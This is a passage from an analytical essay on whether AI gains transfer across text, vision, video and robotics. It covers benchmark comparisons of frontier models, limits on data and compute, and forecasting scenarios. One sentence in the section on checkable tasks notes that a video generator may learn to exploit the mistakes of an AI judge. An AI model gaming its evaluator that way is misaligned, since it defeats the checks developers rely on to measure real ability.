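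Other analyses disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies of language models, one that found three factors and one that found a single factor. Adding people to the data makes a single factor even less plausible, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore fits four abilities. Its estimates at the end of August 2026 put the best models above every group of people in scientific knowledge, but below human experts on an axis defined by puzzles. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the fit depends heavily on its assumptions.

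### Why scores can rise together without transfer

In the earlier example, ten times the compute improved both text and image models, although neither field helped the other. Shared causes like this are stronger inside one company, where each new model gets more compute, more data of every kind and extra training in whatever customers want.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies every skill, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and they do so because customers demand many skills. Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent world in Claude models, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms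 at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude models still did better at software than their general scores predicted, though the gap in maths may have been narrowing.

Correlations between benchmarks can't settle the question either. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories, but none of its categories was vision. The correlations also rise when the models come from a wide range of dates. One benchmark has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI also has separate indices for maths and software, but they don't show whether the two improve at the same rate. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method puts each of them on the scale of the general index.

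### What the leading models can see

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five rivals on 34 visual capabilities in September 2026. These are some of the results, with human scores from the benchmarks they used:

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
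| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D or across views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Recognising things | 77.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 75.6 | 82.6 |

Several models now read as well as people do, though reading was once a common weakness. Astra found objects in photographs more accurately than a specialised detector, scoring 89.1 against 78.4. It did worse when the output had to be an exact measurement. Its errors were about 1.4 times as large as a specialised model's in estimating depth and 2.3 times as large in reconstructing a 3D scene. This weakness may contribute to Astra's poor results on precise robot tasks.

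Models have quickly improved at some of the visual tasks they were best known for failing, such as following a line where it crosses others. On BabyVision, a test of visual skills that young children have, most models scored zero on this task and only Gemini 3 Pro did well, with 83.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. By November, on a different test, Astra traced lines correctly in 84% of cases and Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max in 80%.

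Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) present that test in *HumanSightBench*. They kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that models already found easy. A model gets credit if any of three attempts is right. Astra led with 65.6% overall but scored only 27.5% on counting. For an image with 106 rings of one colour, it answered 56, 78 and 121. Asked to copy a word spelled "cirto", it gave "Grito" each time, which is Spanish for "shout" and fits the speech bubble. Because the questions were chosen to be hard for models, the scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. That selection probably also explains much of the difference from the 82.7 for counting in the table.

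Astra is further behind people when the answer isn't directly visible. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% correctly, while Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6%. Without the images and videos, Astra scored 6.6%, so it could rarely guess the answer from the question alone.

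Video was harder than still images for 23 of the 25 models, by 7.3 points on average. Showing Astra up to 500 frames of a clip instead of 10 raised its video score by 17.9 points, so part of the difficulty is seeing enough of the video. Neither study can show whether models have improved as much at understanding sound as at understanding images and video, because Guo and colleagues removed the soundtracks and Rasheed and colleagues tested only visual capabilities.

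Tests that use clean, computer-generated images can also overstate models' abilities. *MarrBench* (2026) covers classic vision tasks, such as outlining glands in tissue and finding defects on circuit boards. All ten models it tested did worse on real photographs than on generated images. The leader, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 73.8 on generated images and 40.8 on real ones. Larger models also sometimes did worse than smaller ones from the same family on the vision benchmark *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), although some of its categories contain only a few questions.

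### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Two consecutive models from one company, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, offer a better comparison than models released over many years. Points gained are misleading when one score starts near 100%, so the last column gives the share of the older model's failures that disappeared. The text and code scores come from OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Failures removed |
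|---|---|---|---|
| HumanSightBench, all questions | 37.2% | 65.6% | 45% |
| HumanSightBench, line tracing | 28.0% | 84.0% | 78% |
| HumanSightBench, counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 19% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 30.0% | 53.6% | 34% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard maths) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 26% |
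| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |

Vision did not lag behind text and code in this generation, but gains differed as much within each area as between them. Tracing lines improved far more than counting, and command-line work improved far more than software engineering. On DeepSWE, Artificial Analysis measured a small fall, from 72% to 68%. Such large differences between related tasks would be odd if a single underlying ability had improved.

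Separate work on each skill explains this pattern more easily. OpenAI says that Astra combines advances in computer use with targeted training for professional environments, and a model has to read screens to operate a computer. Astra's score for transcribing sheet music rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Such a large gain in a narrow skill could come from specific training or from better vision in general, and outsiders can't tell which.

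### ARC-AGI-3: seeing or describing

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying actions. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark, every frontier model it tested scored below 1%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In one run with that software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

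Astra's notes show that it did this by turning each game into a compact code that listed objects, coordinates, rules and plans. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of moving parts. Another note records that the player is at (24,20), empty-handed and facing west.

This mostly avoids the need for good vision. The games consist of distinct coloured objects at exact positions, so a short description can hold everything that matters. ARC Prize does not specify whether Astra received the frames as pictures or as grids of numbers, which would have required no vision. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% also came from better memory, since the games were the same. Astra still had to work out which coloured cells belonged to one object and what that object did. That is a useful skill, but the same method would be much harder to apply to a crumpled shirt.

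*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 questions about images that no short description can capture, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting patches of fabric that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although it led most rankings of reasoning and coding at the time. The study dates from July 2026, before Astra, whose progress in tracing lines suggests that it would do better.

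Fable 5's coding skill helped once it could write and run programs to analyse the images. Its score rose to 50.6%, the best of the three coding agents tested. Programs worked well for matching shapes and badly for tangled curves, and the models often failed to detect when a program had misread a shadow or a texture. Each question took the agent about 14 minutes and cost $7.63, while people needed about half a minute. Progress in code can therefore carry over to vision through tools, at least for pictures that a program can measure.

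### Whether better reasoning improves answers about images

Much of the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason uses text-only problems, such as maths and coding. Since the same weights also process images, this training could improve a model's answers about images even though it includes none.

A direct test of transfer would compare three copies of one vision-language model: one with no further training, one trained on text problems, and one trained on the same number of image problems. Each copy would answer the same questions twice, once from pictures and once from accurate written descriptions. If the text-trained copy improved only with the descriptions, the training would have improved its reasoning but not its ability to interpret images.

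Studies of finished models suggest where text training could help. All six models that Rasheed and colleagues tested beat the human score of 78.7 on visual maths problems, but none reached the human score of 87.0 on visual logic puzzles, which depend more on the picture. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the 8,573 failures on their benchmark to misreading what was visible, 41% to missing what the scene implied and only 5% to faulty deduction.

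Longer reasoning has also brought modest gains. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning and 10.6% at its highest reasoning setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per question. But in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, Astra's accuracy on questions about what had happened before a scene fell from 64% to 50% when it reasoned for longer. These experiments changed how long a model reasons, not how it was trained, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

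Models gain more from inspecting an image again than from reasoning for longer. When Guo and colleagues let models use coding tools to inspect the images, Claude Opus 5's success rate on 388 of the questions rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. Across four combinations of model and tools, mistakes about objects and sizes became less common, as did missed clues. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't show how far away things are, and mistakes about depth, such as treating two things that overlap in the picture as touching, only fell from 102 to 101.

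## Whether transfer makes continued general progress more likely

Forecasters who treat transfer as a reason to expect more AI progress usually rely on an argument like this:

1. One method has worked in each modality where researchers had enough data.
2. Data and compute will keep growing.
3. Lower error brings useful ability.
4. Gains in one modality carry over to others.

Therefore, general progress will probably continue.

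Much of this argument is older than the evidence on video and robots. In 2020, after the release of GPT-3, the writer Gwern set out the scaling hypothesis. In a passage that Potter quotes, Gwern describes intelligence as simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at enormous scale, and predicts that with more compute "the neural networks will get ever more intelligent". On this view, a field with plenty of data and compute would improve even without transfer from other modalities. Transfer matters most for fields that are short of data, such as robotics.

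### Successes and forgotten failures

Published results may overstate how widely one method works, because researchers tend to publish what succeeds. Suppose they try transformers in 20 fields, succeed in eight, and never write up the other 12 attempts. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule of thumb, gives the chance of success in the next field as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. Someone who had heard only of the successes would estimate 9/10, while someone with the full record would estimate 9/22, or 41%.

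The availability of data adds a second bias. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that scaling worked for language and vision because there were "natural deposits of text and image data", and that physical activity has no comparable source of data. On this view, the well-known successes are in fields where somebody had already collected the data.

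The words "enough data" also make the premise hard to disprove, since its defenders can blame any failure on too little data. But some data contains little that any model could learn. Finance has abundant data, yet transformers forecast exchange rates badly in the 2022 study described earlier.

However, researchers did publish results in which transformers lost to other models on time-series forecasting and tabular data, and later pretrained models reversed much of that deficit in both areas. People forecasting AI progress also care most about the few modalities used at work, which are text, images, sound, video and movement. They can check the results in each of these instead of guessing from a biased sample. The method works in all five, though progress has been slow in the language skills of speech models and in precise movement.

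The premise is weaker outside that list. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) describes the path as less clear in molecular biology and weather prediction, where much of the progress so far came from narrower tools. Counting every field where researchers tried transformers, including abandoned attempts, would show how large the selection effect is.

### How long compute can keep growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The total supply of chips is growing more slowly, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Money may also become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash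 flow in the third quarter. Companies whose capital spending exceeds their operating cash flow have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

A single laboratory's compute can still grow faster than the world's supply if the laboratory takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If a laboratory had 12% of the world's compute and quadrupled its compute every year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have about half of the total after three years. It could not outgrow the supply for much longer.

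The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives a similar date. It forecasts that models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best models deployed when it was written will probably arrive between 2029 and 2031, and that funding will mostly level off after that. Compute should therefore keep growing quickly for a few more years, but rapid growth is much less certain in the 2030s.

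### How much text there is

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) put the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A paper of the same name by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) explains the calculation. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and about four bytes per token. That gives roughly 440 trillion tokens, or 510 trillion after allowing for uncertainty in each number.

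They then assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without losing much quality, and that repeated training on the same text could be worth three to five times as much as a single pass. Keeping a fifth of the text and tripling its value, for example, gives about 300 trillion. Their estimates before these adjustments were:

| Data | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages | 130 |
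| Web pages that search engines index | 510 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 |
| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 |

Villalobos and colleagues expected language models to use up public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Potter writes that the largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and datasets have grown about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using 30 trillion tokens today would need 300 trillion in a little over two years.

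Leading researchers have publicly claimed that the useful text has already run out, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. The report also cites an estimate that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, so the growth of the web adds less human writing than it once did. willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI. The essay estimates that companies already spend about $7 billion a year on data from outside suppliers, and expects that to exceed $100 billion by 2030.

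Progress would continue for a time after the text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer that keeps training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens. This could bring as much benefit as up to 100 times more compute would if the data also grew, but it would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They estimated that it would sustain three to six more years of slowing progress. Developers can also select their data better. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, matched Grok 4, with about 3 trillion, on several benchmarks, and credits careful filtering and removal of duplicates.

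*Slowdown After 2028* argues, more pessimistically, that much of the text is repetitive in ways that no filter removes. Descriptions of 10,000 different churches look varied, but they may all teach a model the same lesson about how to work out what a building is for. This is probably true, but it doesn't make the usual forecasts too optimistic. Researchers fitted the scaling laws to real text, so the laws already include the diminishing returns from repetition.

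### Whether pictures and video can replace text

Images and video seem to be an obvious way to extend the supply of training data, but how far they extend it depends on how many tokens of text an image or a second of video is equivalent to. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second, they total 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text of the indexed web. But the image model Chameleon uses 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the total is about 20,000 trillion tokens, or 40 times the indexed web.

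This explains much of why two Epoch AI forecasts appear to contradict each other. Villalobos and colleagues valued an image at about 30 tokens and concluded that images and video would not change their forecast much. *AI in 2030* used existing ways of turning images into tokens and suggested that other modalities might increase the public data stock tenfold or more. It added that the extra data would help only if training on it brought comparable gains in valuable abilities.

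For language ability, the exchange rate between images and text should be the amount of text that would improve a model's language as much as an image does. The joint-training experiments described earlier, including those by Tong and colleagues, put this rate close to zero. If it were exactly zero, even a quadrillion image tokens would not improve a model's language.

The need to keep enough text in the training mixture also limits how much visual data a developer can add. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested many mixtures and found that about 70% text was a good share for preserving language ability. A developer with 300 trillion tokens of text who kept to that share could add only about 130 trillion tokens of visual data. The experiments used a trillion tokens, so the best share may be different with hundreds of trillions.

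Transcribing speech from videos produces relatively little text. People speak at no more than about five tokens a second, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Even if someone talked through all 10 trillion seconds of online video, the transcripts would hold at most 50 trillion tokens, about a tenth as many as the indexed web contains.

Visual data is much more useful for vision itself, and Tong and colleagues found that vision needs far more data than language does. The supply of visual data can also grow quickly. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if every camera sensor made in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce about 1,000 times the existing stock of video. By contrast, 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. It is therefore safer to assume that data will keep growing for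 video than for text.

This helps supporters of world models, who think AI should learn from the world itself and not only from descriptions of it. The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video* presents Tong and colleagues' work as a step in that direction. Their model for predicting a moving camera's view followed the instruction "get out of the shadow!", although its training had included no such instructions. But better scene prediction doesn't show that video can replace text for improving reasoning or writing.

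### Lower error and useful ability

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* separates several claims people may be making when they say that AI is "hitting a wall". One is that the scaling laws have stopped working, for which it found little public evidence. Another is that each further step requires more money, power and data, which it found convincing. The claim relevant to this premise is that the loss keeps falling but performance on real tasks improves less than expected. As a counterexample, Epoch AI cites GPT-4.5, which scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on a test of science questions. Across many models, scores on this test had risen by about 14% for each tenfold increase in compute, so GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend.

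That evidence comes from text, where the link between loss and ability is strongest, perhaps because text already contains the results of human thought, as Levine argues. The link was looser in the experiments with images, speech and robots described earlier, so forecasters should be more cautious about expecting lower loss to bring greater ability in those modalities.

Even where the link holds, it is hard to predict when a new ability will appear. Epoch AI notes that scores usually rise predictably once a model has begun to improve at a task, but that nobody can extrapolate from scores that are still no better than guessing. Dyna-2's robots, for example, suddenly succeeded with the lockbox key.

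Spiegel's deeper objection is that a model can lower its loss without understanding anything. He describes a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. One of its rules was that if B4 had not been played before A4, square B4 was empty, which isn't always true. Likewise, a language model could learn from how people use the two words that a fridge doesn't fit in an apple, without knowing the size of either. Spiegel argues that such rules aren't enough to sweep a floor or wash dishes, and that combining modalities is "sure to fail in the near term" as a route to human-level AI.

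Spiegel wrote this before general-purpose models could control robots directly. Rules about which words go together can't easily explain Astra's results on RoboDojo, or how it corrected for reversed coordinate axes. He seems to have been right that housework would be hard, since the leading models still nearly always fail to load a dishwasher, but too confident that multimodal training could make no progress on it.

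### Whether gains carry over

Gains often fail to carry over even within text, which is the simplest objection to the last premise. willdepue argues that leading models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had equally good data for each. If so, the skills models learn from code do not spread very far by themselves. Two abilities can also improve together just because both benefit from more compute, as in the earlier example.

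Spiegel adds that developers combine modalities the wrong way. Most systems turn text and images into a shared internal format but use separate components to interpret and produce each kind of data. He expects this to leave models with inconsistent concepts. He would prefer one perception system for images, text and video, and one action system for writing, moving and handling objects.

The experiments give him only limited support. Training on all modalities from the start instead of adding images later improved scores by about a point. Shared processing can also develop without anyone designing it. The Decoder reports that Tong and colleagues' model used nearly the same experts to understand images as to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. However, this result covers two visual skills, not vision and language.

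Gains carry over well from language to other modalities, but the gains back to language are small. Text improves image understanding and generation, vision-language models make robots better at following instructions, and models that program well tend to control robots well. Progress has also been fastest in text and code, which makes this the more useful direction for transfer. Vision and robotics should therefore benefit as long as language models keep improving. If language models stall, there is little evidence so far that better video models would help them improve again.

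### Tasks that a program can check

Much recent progress in language models has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, a developer gives the model a programming problem, runs tests on its answers and trains it to produce more answers like the correct ones. This needs little human data. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1 model started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, and generated trillions of tokens from them. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that generating a high-quality dataset this way would take about as much compute as training on it, roughly doubling the total compute.

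Modalities differ in how easily a program can check a model's output. Code has tests, and mathematics has proof checkers and known answers. When a program draws 106 rings, the correct count is already known, so developers can generate endless counting problems, but skills learned on generated images may not fully carry over to photographs. No simple program can check whether the movement in a generated video looks natural. Another AI model can judge it, but the video generator may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Robots have a clear test of success, such as whether a plug is in its socket, but simulated contact is inaccurate and real trials are slow.

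Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol far more in very hard mathematics than in counting objects. The availability of automatic checks may explain part of this uneven progress. It can't explain all of it, because Astra barely improved on one software engineering test, and software is the standard example of work that a program can check.

Hard problems with checkable answers may also run short. willdepue argues that developers are quickly using up the ones available online and increasingly pay experts to write more. willdepue also attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to deliberate data collection. If this is right, the recent speed of progress in text and code is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve in modalities where nobody has yet built a large supply of checkable tasks. Those modalities still gain something indirectly, for example when a model that has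 become better at programming writes code to move a robot.

### Broad, fast and lasting progress

"General progress will continue" can mean that progress will be broad, that it will be fast, or that it will not stall. Imagine three possible futures:

| Future | Text | Images | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | improves slowly for decades | improves slowly for decades | improves slowly for decades |
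| B | improves quickly for decades | hardly improves | hardly improves |
| C | improves quickly, then stops in 2031 | improves quickly, then stops in 2031 | improves quickly, then stops in 2031 |

Progress is broad in A and C, and fast in B and C until 2031. It does not stall in A, and text progress does not stall in B. Strong transfer is compatible with A and C but not with B, where rapid improvement in text models does not help with images or robots. Evidence of transfer is therefore mostly evidence that progress will be broad, and is of little help in deciding whether A or C is more likely.

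The speed of progress depends mainly on how quickly the inputs grow. The earlier example assumed that error falls with compute to the power −0.1 in text and −0.2 in images. If compute grows fivefold a year, text error falls by 15% a year and image error by 28%. If compute grows by only 30% a year, they fall by about 3% and 5%. The relation between the two modalities is the same in both cases, but progress is more than five times as fast in the first. Transfer can speed up a field that lacks data by giving it improvements developed in other fields, but it can't make up for a general slowdown.

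Transfer can make both general progress and a general stall more likely. Suppose each of four modalities has a 20% chance of stalling within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that none stalls is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the chance that all four stall is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four depend completely on the same source of progress, there is an 80% chance that none stalls and a 20% chance that all do. Complete dependence therefore roughly doubles the chance that progress continues everywhere, and makes a stall everywhere 125 times as likely. The real modalities lie between these extremes, and image models and robots rely more on language models than language models rely on them.

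Forecasts that cite other modalities should therefore be separated into claims about breadth and claims about duration. In an essay, willdepue expects physical work to be automated about three years after knowledge work. This is a claim about breadth and speed, and the essay gives no calculation for it. The essay also argues that data sets the pace of automation, which suggests that the delay will depend on how quickly companies can record physical work. Playground's forecast for robots is based on a measured trend, but the trend is short.

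Epoch AI's forecast that scaling can continue until 2030 does not necessarily depend on transfer. It expects there to be enough data if either multimodal data or synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, proves useful enough. If synthetic data works well, language models could keep improving without learning anything from images, and transfer would mainly affect how much vision and robotics benefit from that improvement. If it doesn't, continued progress in language would depend on models learning much more from images and video than they have in experiments so far.
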